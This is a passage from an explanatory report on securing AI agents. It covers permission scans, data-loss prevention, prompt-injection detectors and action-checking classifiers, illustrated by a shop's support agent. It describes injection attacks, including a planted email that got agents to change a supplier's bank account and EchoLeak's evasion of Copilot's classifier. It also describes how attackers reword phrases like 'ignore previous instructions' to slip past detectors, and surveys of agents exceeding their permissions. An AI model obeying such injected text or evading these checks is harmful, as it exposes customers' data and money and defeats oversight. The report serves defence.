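A posture tool can apply this rule by marking each of an agent's tools with the properties it adds and flagging the agent if its tools together cover all three. Combining the tools' properties is reasonable because, as *MCP-38* (2026) points out, an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of everything connected to it. The shop's agent fails this check before anyone has attacked it. Similarly, Microsoft's Defender examines an agent's tool combinations and assigns a risk factor to agents that are especially exposed to indirect prompt injection, according to Microsoft (2026). If an exposed agent can use MCP tools without approval, Microsoft's high-severity recommendation is to have a person approve those actions.

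A narrower rule could miss the shop's problem. One of Microsoft's ten sets of queries looks for agents that let the model choose an email's recipient. The shop could pass this check by sending every reply to the address on the ticket, but in this attack that address belongs to the stranger.

Someone also has to mark the tools correctly. If customer records contain delivery notes that customers typed, the record lookup returns untrusted text as well as private data. An agent that only opens records and pays refunds would then have all three properties, even though it never reads email.

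### What the Rule of Two costs

Each way of removing a property takes away part of what the shop wanted. Meta suggests that an email assistant could process messages only from trusted senders, but a support desk can't do that. Without private data, the agent could explain the returns policy but couldn't find Ann's order. The shop could instead have a person approve every reply. At one minute per draft, checking replies to 1,000 emails a day would take nearly 17 hours, and Meta warns that people may approve warnings without reading them.

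*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes a fixed rule of this kind for an invented company. If an agent can read the database, the system removes its permission to send external email or make web requests. Under this rule, the shop's agent could find Ann's order but couldn't write back to her. Noyan acknowledges that such rules disrupt legitimate work unless they distinguish, for example, an internal web address from a public one.

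A better exception for the shop is a database login that opens only the record of the customer on the ticket. But a check that marks the lookup tool only as "private data" would still flag the agent, because it doesn't account for that restriction.

Splitting the work between agents can hide the problem instead of solving it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an accounts-payable team of five agents built on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with mathematically verified security properties. One agent read suppliers' emails, while others checked invoices, approved payments and made them. A coordinator managed the bank's list of payees. Each agent followed the Rule of Two when checked alone.

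Alhindi then drew a graph of which agents could pass text to which others. The team of agents breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents met this condition because text from an email could reach them through messages or a shared ledger.

To test the prediction, Alhindi planted an email with a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those runs. No money went to the attacker during the runs because the payments had already been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have used the new one. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that used no model and extracted only the invoice number, order number,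 total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent. The test covered one team of agents and one attack, all on gpt-4o-mini, so the rates are weak evidence about other systems. The routes are more informative, because the graph showed them before any run.

A similar fix for the shop would be a form with a field for the order number and a menu of complaints. Ann could choose "arrived damaged" and get her refund. A customer with an unusual problem would have to wait for a staff member.

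### What a scan can't determine

The shop's graph is the same whether Ann or the stranger is writing, so a posture check doesn't show whether today's use is legitimate. Microsoft accepts this limit and also recommends checking actions at run time. It notes that an attacker who influences an agent's plan may cause harm "entirely within the agent's allowed permissions". OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't show which specific actions someone has authorised.

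Permissions can also change between scans. Microsoft's inventory stores snapshots of each agent, so an agent could receive extra access for one session and lose it before the next snapshot. Checks that run whenever a setting changes, as some of AWS's do, narrow this gap but don't necessarily close it, because issuing a temporary credential may not change any setting the tool monitors.

An agent's permissions are also harder to check when they depend on who is using it. By default, Copilot Studio runs an agent's tools with the user's credentials, which is safer than giving every user the maker's access. But the same agent may then be harmless when a warehouse worker uses it and able to open the payroll when a finance director does. A scan of the agent's settings would miss that difference unless the scanner also worked out what every possible user can access.

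Alhindi's system avoids both difficulties by fixing all permissions before the agents start. The check uses the same specification that the kernel enforces, so its result stays valid while the agents run. The system suits a fixed team of agents better than one that creates new agents or needs new access as it works.

### Cutting permissions before anything goes wrong

The best argument for posture management is that it can limit harm without judging an agent's intentions. The permissions worth removing are mostly standing ones, which an identity keeps whether or not the current task needs them.

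Agents probably have many permissions that could be removed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. That figure isn't specific to agents, but the paper also cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less powerful one would have been enough. Removing an unneeded permission is therefore more reliable than leaving the choice of tool to the model.

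Alhindi measured the effect of removing an agent's access to functions its task doesn't need, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. The test ran each of 249 attack cases from banking and workplace chat three times. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% when the kernel allowed only the functions each task needed. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with full access and 58% with restricted access. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real drop of that size.

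Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, to simulate an attacker in full control of the agent. The kernel still stopped 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%. This is stronger evidence for the argument than the fall to 7%, because it doesn't depend on how easily one model is fooled.

The permissions in these tests are a best case because they came from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a company usually has to grant access before it knows the task. Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks for the invented company's departments and found 46 instances in which a plausible task needed a permission its department didn't have. Revising the policy and the permissions reduced these to three. Noyan also proposes a trained model that would narrow the permissions further for each task, but hasn't yet tested the full system. An attacker who influences the task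 description could mislead that model.

Every attack that succeeded under Alhindi's restrictions used only functions the task needed. About half used the payment function, which the agent had for paying a bill, to pay the attacker instead. The shop can't protect Ben by removing functions either, since answering a complaint requires both the record lookup and the reply. A login that expires with the ticket and opens only one customer's record would protect him. A cap of $500 per refund doesn't limit the total loss if an attacker can trigger hundreds of refunds, so the payment account should also have a daily cap. Decisions about individual tool calls can then deal with misuse within these limits.

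### Many surveys and no product tests

Vendors often argue for fewer permissions by citing a survey of 205 security and platform leaders by Teleport (2026), which sells identity controls for infrastructure. Teleport reports an incident rate of 76% for organisations with over-privileged AI and 17% for those with least-privileged access, and concludes that restricting access can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times. The survey can't show that restricting access caused the difference, because companies that restrict access may be more careful in other ways, and a company that has just had an incident is more likely to describe its permissions as excessive. According to InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise in Security* (2026), the survey's overall incident rate of 59% also includes leaders who only strongly suspected an incident.

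Other surveys find that agents often exceed their limits. Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and 47% had had an incident involving an agent in the past year. Claw Times reports that the sample was 445 IT and security professionals. The Paypers says Token Security commissioned a second survey from the Alliance, which had 418 respondents. The Alliance reports that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments and that only 11% of respondents automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope.

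IT and security leaders may misjudge their agents' permissions. In a survey of 202 of them, reported by SecurityBrief UK, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% of the organisations gave agents least-privilege access, and 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. These answers suggest that excess permissions are common, but they don't show how much harm the permissions caused or whether a posture tool would have prevented it.

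Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Wiz describe their checks but don't report how many risky agents the checks find or how many harmless ones they flag. There seem to be no independent tests of these products on agents. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A tester could set up 100 agents in a cloud account and configure a known number of them to have all three of Meta's properties. Some of those should get the third property indirectly, through a second agent or an unregistered MCP server. The tester would then record which agents each product flags.

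## Stopping data leaks through agents

Permissions determine which records the shop's agent can open. Once a record is open, data loss prevention (DLP) software can still stop the data from going somewhere it shouldn't. To do this, the software has to recognise the data, and most methods rely on the words or digits staying the same. Agents often change them by summarising, translating and merging what they read, and they sometimes draw conclusions that appear in none of their sources.

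### Five ways to recognise Ben's record

Suppose Ben's record includes the shop's standard complaint form, which a clerk filled in when Ben's toaster broke. It contains his name, his address at 14 Mill Lane and his customer number, BK-4471902. The clerk also typed in his card number and a delivery note: "Tuesdays and Thursdays leave with neighbour, at dialysis." The file is labelled Confidential.

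The card number is the easiest part to find because it follows a pattern. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a rule that looks for 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check, a checksum designed to catch typing errors. About one random number in ten also passes, so the rule reports high confidence only when it finds an expiry date or a listed keyword within 300 characters. The keywords include "visa" and "cvv2" but also "reference number", so an email that quotes a parcel's reference number could occasionally trigger the rule.

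A dictionary is a list of words or phrases. A dictionary of medical terms would match "dialysis" in the delivery note, but also in a clinic's harmless email about buying a kettle. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains how a company can set the confidence level a match must reach. A higher level causes fewer false alarms but misses more sensitive data.

Exact data match compares a text with the shop's own customer table. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes tables of up to 100 million rows, which a company can refresh daily. The company uploads only hashes, which are scrambled versions of the values that the software can compare without storing the originals. The software searches for a primary element, such as Ben's customer number, and then for supporting elements nearby, such as his name and address. The primary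 element must follow a recognisable pattern. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* advises against using street addresses or full names as primary elements, because they produce too many matches or vary too much. So if the agent sends the stranger Ben's address and recent orders without his customer number, a rule that uses that number as its primary element won't detect the leak.

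A document fingerprint identifies the form rather than the customer. Microsoft's version hashes the wording of a blank template and looks for documents that share that wording. An administrator can require a partial match, set between 30% and 90%, or an exact match, which fails if the text differs at all. A partial match would catch Ben's form if it were attached to an email, whatever the clerk had written in it.

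A sensitivity label is a mark stored with a file or email, such as Public or Confidential. A DLP rule can act on the label without examining the text, so it works equally well on a card number and a delivery note. A rule that relies on labels can't act on an unlabelled file.

### What rewriting does to each method

The table shows how each method copes when the agent rewrites Ben's form.

| Method | Summary | Translation | Merging with other text | Inference |
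|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card pattern | Works if the digits stay | Works, with high confidence only if the keyword lists cover the language | Loses confidence if the keyword ends up far from the number | Fails |
| Dictionary | Fails if "dialysis" becomes "treatment" | Fails unless the list has the foreign word | Works | Fails |
| Exact data match | Fails without the customer number | Usually works, since names and numbers stay the same | Fails if the name and number end up too far apart | Fails |
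| Fingerprint | Fails | Fails | Fails if the form becomes a small part of a long document | Fails |
| Label | Works if the summary inherits it | Works if the translation inherits it | Works if inherited, but may be too low for the combination | Works if the new text inherits it |

Any method that examines the text can miss sensitive information that a reader could infer from it. "Nobody is home at 14 Mill Lane on Tuesdays" contains no card number, medical term or customer number, but it would help a burglar. Combining harmless data can also produce sensitive information. A delivery schedule and a list of addresses might each deserve a low sensitivity label, but together they show when particular houses are empty.

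Labels do best in the table, provided that new text inherits them. Microsoft's products differ on this. In Agent 365, its service for running custom agents, Microsoft says new content doesn't inherit labels from its sources. In Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across Office apps, new documents and emails inherit the highest-priority label among their sources, although users can override it.

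*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) reviewed 200 samples from agent pipelines for leaks of meaning as well as exact text. Useful information had leaked in 100 of them, and exact matching missed 12 of those 100. It would probably miss more if an agent mostly paraphrased.

None of the five methods determines whether the recipient is entitled to the data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats disclosing data to the wrong recipient and failing to recognise sensitive data as separate kinds of failure. Many DLP rules distinguish recipients inside the organisation from those outside it, which doesn't help a shop whose customers are all outside. The shop still has to compare the recipient with the customer on the ticket.

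### Where to put the check

The most reliable place to stop a leak is before the model reads anything. In Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* (2026), Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security vendor Concentric AI, argues that an agent can't leak a file it can't read. But the agent also can't use that file for legitimate work. For the shop, the login that opens only the record on the ticket is a workable compromise.

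A check on the prompt mainly protects a company from leaks by its own staff and from sending data to an outside model provider. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) recounts that Samsung employees pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT in March 2023. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway that checks prompts before they go to a model provider. Depending on the policy, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the model's response. If the shop used substitutes, the model provider would never receive Ben's address, but the gateway could put the real address back into the reply to the stranger.

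A check on the final output misses data that leaks earlier. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents on tasks involving private data in healthcare, finance, law and business. It counted a leak whenever an agent shared data that the task didn't require. Private data leaked into the final answer in 27.2% of runs, and anywhere in the answer, the agents' messages or their shared memory in 68.9%. Auditing only the final answers would have missed about three in five of the runs with a leak. Much of this data stayed inside the system, so the figures measure unnecessary exposure more than theft. The tests also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

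The last place to stop a leak is the outgoing tool call. When the shop's agent tries to send an email, a gateway can check the text and the recipient together before the email goes out. This is harder if the agent runs its own code and opens an encrypted connection that the gateway can't read. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that if an agent has been hijacked, checking for patterns that look like sensitive data matters less than deciding whether the agent should have read the data or contacted that destination.

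### Microsoft's controls for Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails, files and chats that the user has permission to read. Purview, Microsoft's DLP product, has several controls for Copilot. According to Microsoft, one rule keeps the contents of files and emails with a given label, such as Confidential, out of Copilot's answers, although Copilot may still list the item as a source. Two other rules check prompts for sensitive information such as card numbers. One stops Copilot from answering, and the other lets it answer from internal sources but not search the web. Microsoft says that if a label also encrypts a file, Copilot can return the file's contents only if the user has the right to both view and extract them.

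These controls have gaps. The prompt rules check what the user types but not the files they upload with it. The label rule covers emails sent since 1 January 2025 but not calendar invitations. A policy change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

Until 2026 the label rule also covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. The enforcing service looked up each label using the file's online address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Office apps would supply the label directly. The rule would then cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever Office apps can open them, including on local drives. Microsoft scheduled the rollout for mid-April to May 2026, and customers didn't have to change their policies. The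 extension closes this gap without using a model to judge content, but it still works only if someone has labelled the file.

Coverage of other agents is uneven. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists full coverage for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents, only data classification for Security Copilot agents, and no information protection for Anthropic's Claude Enterprise agents. Even where DLP is available, an administrator has to add each Agent 365 agent to a policy, as they would a new employee. Microsoft warns that an agent can run for months without coverage and without any alert to the company. Microsoft (2026) also extended prompt checks to agents that customers build on Foundry, its development platform, but only where an administrator sets them up.

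Blocking an agent can also cause problems. Purview can block an Agent 365 agent's emails, Teams messages and shared files, but the agent isn't notified, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the effects. If the shop used a rule like this that wrongly blocked Ann's confirmation, the agent might close her ticket as if she had received it.

### The rule that missed two folders

In January and February 2026, the label rule failed for some customers, and Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled Confidential despite DLP policies that excluded them. Microsoft tracked the incident as CW1226324. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) reports that the bug affected emails in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders but not inboxes.

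Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes the rule working as intended. After the fix reached his organisation, the site's author sent a Confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day, but according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, it was unclear whether the date referred to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. Within three hours of logging the issue, it had identified a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the two folders despite their labels, and had started to deploy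 a fix. On 19 February Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout to the remaining environments, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

Microsoft later said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide, and that the problem gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That would make the incident less serious than a breach by an outsider, but Copilot still processed emails that companies had configured it to exclude. According to TechInformed (2026), public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't show when the defect first appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

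This was an ordinary code error in a deterministic control. The rule required software to check a label and withhold the email, without interpreting what the email said. The failures depended on which folder an email was in. If the model had misclassified sensitive emails, the failures should have depended on the emails' content and appeared in any folder. Microsoft hasn't published the faulty code, so the exact error is unknown, but the model apparently summarised text that should never have reached it.

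A bug in a deterministic check produces the same failure every time, which makes it easier to find. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test, since confidential messages regularly end up there. A company could put a labelled email in each folder, ask Copilot about all of them, and repeat the test after every update.

### EchoLeak

An earlier vulnerability in the same product, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), worked differently. An attacker could email an employee instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it could follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker through a link, without the employee clicking on anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, identifies it as another case of his "lethal trifecta". Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025)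 reports that researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

CW1226324 occurred without an attacker, and a correct label check would have prevented it. In EchoLeak, by contrast, Copilot had permission to read the data, and the attacker's text influenced what it did next. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's trained classifier for prompt injection and also got around a fixed rule that redacted links. Microsoft could patch that route, but the underlying weakness to prompt injection is harder to fix.

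Purview now has a fixed rule that can block the first step of such an attack. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a control that keeps emails sent from outside domains out of Copilot's answers. It checks the sender's domain, not the text, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the email. In a test reported in Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), Copilot could no longer find a message from Google that was still in the inbox.

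The control went into preview in June 2026 and is off by default. Microsoft has postponed general availability to June 2027. The control hides useful emails sent by clients and partners. Office365ITPros found that it also treats other branches of the same organisation as external if they have separate Microsoft 365 accounts. The site suggests applying it only to likely targets, such as executives. Neither this control nor Meta's suggestion of reading only emails from trusted senders suits a support desk.

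### Classifying data by its meaning

If the agent writes that Ben "is out for treatment on Tuesdays", a rule that looks for card or customer numbers won't detect it, but a language model can recognise it as health information about a named person. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses a model to check prompts before they reach a coding agent. The company describes sensitive data, with examples, in a plain-text policy file, and the model returns "allow", "block" or "review". The policy can cover information with no fixed format, such as an unreleased product plan or a Korean phrase marking a document as internal. It can also include instructions for distinguishing customer data from an anonymised example.

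Park and colleagues tested the system on 927 prompts that they had kept separate while writing the policy. It stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts, or 96.5%, and 17 of 559 harmless ones, or 3.0%. (At that rate, the shop would hold back about 30 harmless replies in every 1,000.) The researchers generated the prompts from templates, so real ones may be harder to classify. They then gave the same policy to three other models:

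| Model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 86.4% to 96.5% for the four models, which omits the weakest result. The same policy can evidently provide very different protection depending on the model, and the policy's format matters too. When the researchers rewrote the policy as structured data, the original model stopped 92.7% of sensitive prompts and 1.3% of harmless ones.

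Identifying every kind of sensitive data in a text is probably harder than deciding whether to block the text. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) planted invented sensitive snippets among comments extracted from 1,000 files and asked models to label them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave a complete and correct set of labels 80.0% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if the software masks only what the model labels, a diagnosis the model misses could still leak, even if the model catches the card number beside it.

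Classification by meaning is also less repeatable than pattern matching. Park and colleagues ran their final test only once, so their results don't show how often the same prompt would get a different verdict on a second run. About 10% of the model's answers weren't in the required format, and the researchers used a fallback method to read them. The system is designed to block a prompt when the answer isn't valid, so the false-alarm rate would presumably have been higher if they had applied that rule strictly.

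With a pattern rule, an auditor can see the matched digits, the nearby keyword and the rule itself. PolicyGuard's model returns a decision and a category such as "personal data", which doesn't explain why one sentence counted as personal data and another didn't. A model can also write an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached the decision. To investigate a decision later, the company would need to keep the original text, the policy and the exact model version. Keeping the text creates another copy of the data that DLP is supposed to protect.

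The classifier's location matters for the same reason. A company that uses a cloud service to find its most sensitive documents has to send them to that service first, as *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out. The payments company avoids this by running its classifier on its own systems. Even so, *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* claims only to reduce exposure, not to catch every sensitive value.

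Most of these designs combine fixed patterns with models. *SafeGPT* (2026) first uses patterns to find access keys and card numbers, then uses a trained model to find names and internal projects from context, and then checks whether the text is similar in meaning to the company's own documents. For the shop, a fixed rule could block any reply that contains another customer's number, and a model could send doubtful text to staff. Even with a login limited to the record on the ticket, the model would be useful for catching details about other people in that record, such as the name of the neighbour who takes in Ben's parcels.

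## From web firewalls to prompt-injection detectors

DLP software checks what leaves the shop, so stopping the stranger's email before the agent reads it requires a tool that checks what comes in. Websites use a web application firewall (WAF) for this, and vendors now sell a counterpart for AI under names such as "AI firewall" and "guardrail". But a WAF is a backup for flaws that programmers can reliably fix in their own code, and nobody has found such a fix for prompt injection.

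### What a WAF matches

A WAF splits each incoming request into parts, such as the address, the cookies and the form fields, and converts each part to a standard form, because an attacker can encode the same character in several ways. It then compares the parts with its signatures, which are mostly regular expressions for pieces of text found in known attacks. Some WAFs block a request on the first match. OWASP's Core Rule Set instead adds points for each match and blocks the request when the total reaches a limit.

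Suppose customers can look up their orders on a shop's website by typing a surname, which the program pastes into a database command. An attacker types a single quotation mark, which the database treats as the end of the surname, and then a condition that is always true. The database returns everyone's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. A signature can look for a quotation mark followed by such a condition. It can't block every quotation mark, because names like O'Brien contain one. It also can't list every condition that is always true, because there are infinitely many. The WAF will therefore stop the common versions of the attack but miss some unusual ones.

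Parameterised queries remove the cause of SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a gap where the surname belongs, and the database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it only compares whatever the attacker types with surnames. According to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites were protected against them. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made the attacks rare. A WAF is still useful for old code that nobody has fixed, but a company with parameterised queries doesn't depend on the WAF's signatures to catch every attack.

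### Training a model to separate instructions from data

David C argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may not follow the same course. Developers can mark part of a prompt as data, train the model to prioritize instructions from the right source, or add a prompt-injection detector. In his view, all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't have.

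Training is the best test of this argument because it changes the model itself. A developer gives the model tasks in which a document or tool result contains a planted instruction, and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a way to produce such attacks in bulk. OpenAI used self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, to train the GPT-Red model to attack other models. OpenAI uses the weaknesses it finds to make its other models more robust.

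Results against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, do show low attack success rates, including some for adaptive attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for August 2026. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives those from the October card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports on two of Anthropic's models.

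| Model | Kind of attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct: the user tries to override higher-priority instructions | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect: the instructions are in an email, webpage, file or tool result | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct | About 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect | About 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive, against a coding agent | 2.09% |
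| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive, against a coding agent | 0.41% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the companies. OpenAI may also have changed its attacks between August and October. Anthropic's later model, which has two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, did better still on an outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most robust model to date against indirect injection.

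These rates are probably lower than a pessimistic reader of David C would have predicted. But some attacks still succeed, so a persistent attacker may eventually get through, whereas a parameterised query stops SQL injection however many times the attacker tries. David C said only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and the evidence so far fits that.

Indirect attacks may succeed more often partly because an agent is supposed to act on some of the requests it finds in data. Ann's email is data, but it contains a refund request that the shop wants the agent to respond to. A database never has to act on the surname in a query. So even if training taught the agent to separate the shop's instructions perfectly from a customer's email, the agent would still have to decide which of the customer's requests to grant.

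### From a score to a block

Cisco describes guardrails as the AI counterpart of WAFs and says they examine a model's inputs and outputs, whichever model the company uses. Agent Security Index, a directory of security tools for agents, listed 17 prompt-injection firewalls and guardrails in November 2026, including one that is part of Cloudflare's WAF. The directory checks its listings against the vendors' websites, but its lab results for all 17 were pending, so buyers can't yet use it to find out which ones work.

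The typical product contains a detector trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. The detector gives each new text a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the software blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold the company chooses, such as 0.8. Applying the threshold is as deterministic as any firewall rule, but the score is harder to check. An administrator can trace each point from the Core Rule Set to the signature that matched, but has no written rule to consult to find out why the detector gave a particular email 0.83.

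Suppose Ann writes, "Please ignore my previous email, I only need the postage back." A prompt-injection detector might score this message 0.7, because many injected instructions tell the model to ignore something. A stranger's polite request for another customer's address might score 0.4. Any threshold low enough to block the stranger also blocks Ann. A better detector might reverse the two scores, but they would still be based on the wording, which doesn't establish whose records the writer is entitled to receive.

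David C warns against tools that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways. A trained detector recognises many rewordings that a list of phrases would miss, but an attacker can keep rewording until the detector's score falls below the threshold. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how their product reduces the risk.

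### Ten attacks in a million messages

Like the skill scanners, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read a million emails, webpages and files a day, and ten of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of attacks will find about ten. If it also flags 1% of the harmless items, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 1,000 will be real. At one minute per alert, reviewing them would take 167 hours a day, or the full working day of about 21 people.

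For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. The company could lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks. The share of alerts that are real also depends on how many attacks arrive. If an attack campaign made 10,000 of the million items malicious, the same detector would produce 9,900 true alerts and 9,900 false ones.

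The damage from false alarms depends on what the software does when it flags a message. If it deletes the message, the company loses 10,000 legitimate messages a day. If it warns the agent, or blocks the agent's access to customer records while the agent handles that message, a false alarm does much less harm.

### Fifty attempts

Repetition helps an attacker against a detector too. If a detector misses 2% of attacks and an attacker makes 50 attempts, each unaffected by the results of the others, the chance that the detector catches them all is 0.98^50, or 36%, so the chance that it misses at least one is 64%.

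Attempts often aren't independent. Many detectors give the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked email 50 times gets it blocked 50 times. An attacker who learns from each block and rewrites the email can do better than 64%. Some targets are also harder than others. According to VentureBeat, a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026 gives a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt in one setting without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 40 tries at that rate. The measured rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Presumably nearly all attacks failed in some test cases, while in others an attack succeeded early.

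The same problem affects layered defences. If two detectors each miss 2% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 0.04% of attacks will pass both. But detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks, and in the worst case the second detector adds nothing and 2% still get through.

Repeated attempts also expose the attacker. On average, 49 of the 50 emails trigger an alert. If the shop suspends an account after three blocked emails, the attacker's chance of getting one past the detector falls from 64% to about 6%, assuming independent attempts. An attacker can open more accounts, so the shop would also need to recognise similar emails from different senders. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

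### Judging the action instead of the text

A second kind of model checks whether the action an agent proposes serves the user's request, rather than looking for an attack in what the agent reads. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one that Google built for Chrome's agent, which can click and type on websites for the user. It is called the User Alignment Critic. The agent's main model plans the next step using the content of the page, which may include an attacker's text. The critic, a separate model, receives only metadata about the proposed action and approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the main model makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

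The critic never receives the unfiltered page, so an attacker can't address it directly. The attacker may still influence it indirectly, because the main model reads the page before proposing an action. Chrome also runs an injection classifier on each page and uses some fixed checks, such as a list of sensitive sites that the agent can visit only with the user's confirmation. Google Cloud writes that the critic "vetoes the action instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent. Parker makes the weaker claim that it adds a layer of defence. Neither publishes how often the critic misses a harmful action or rejects a good one.

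Anthropic publishes error rates for Claude Code, its coding agent. Its auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier, which is a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow tools that can only read or search, and edits to files inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

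The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which is where injected instructions usually arrive. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about the actions that the filter flagged. Anthropic measured both:

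| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also made the classifier miss more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

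A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to only one retry. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

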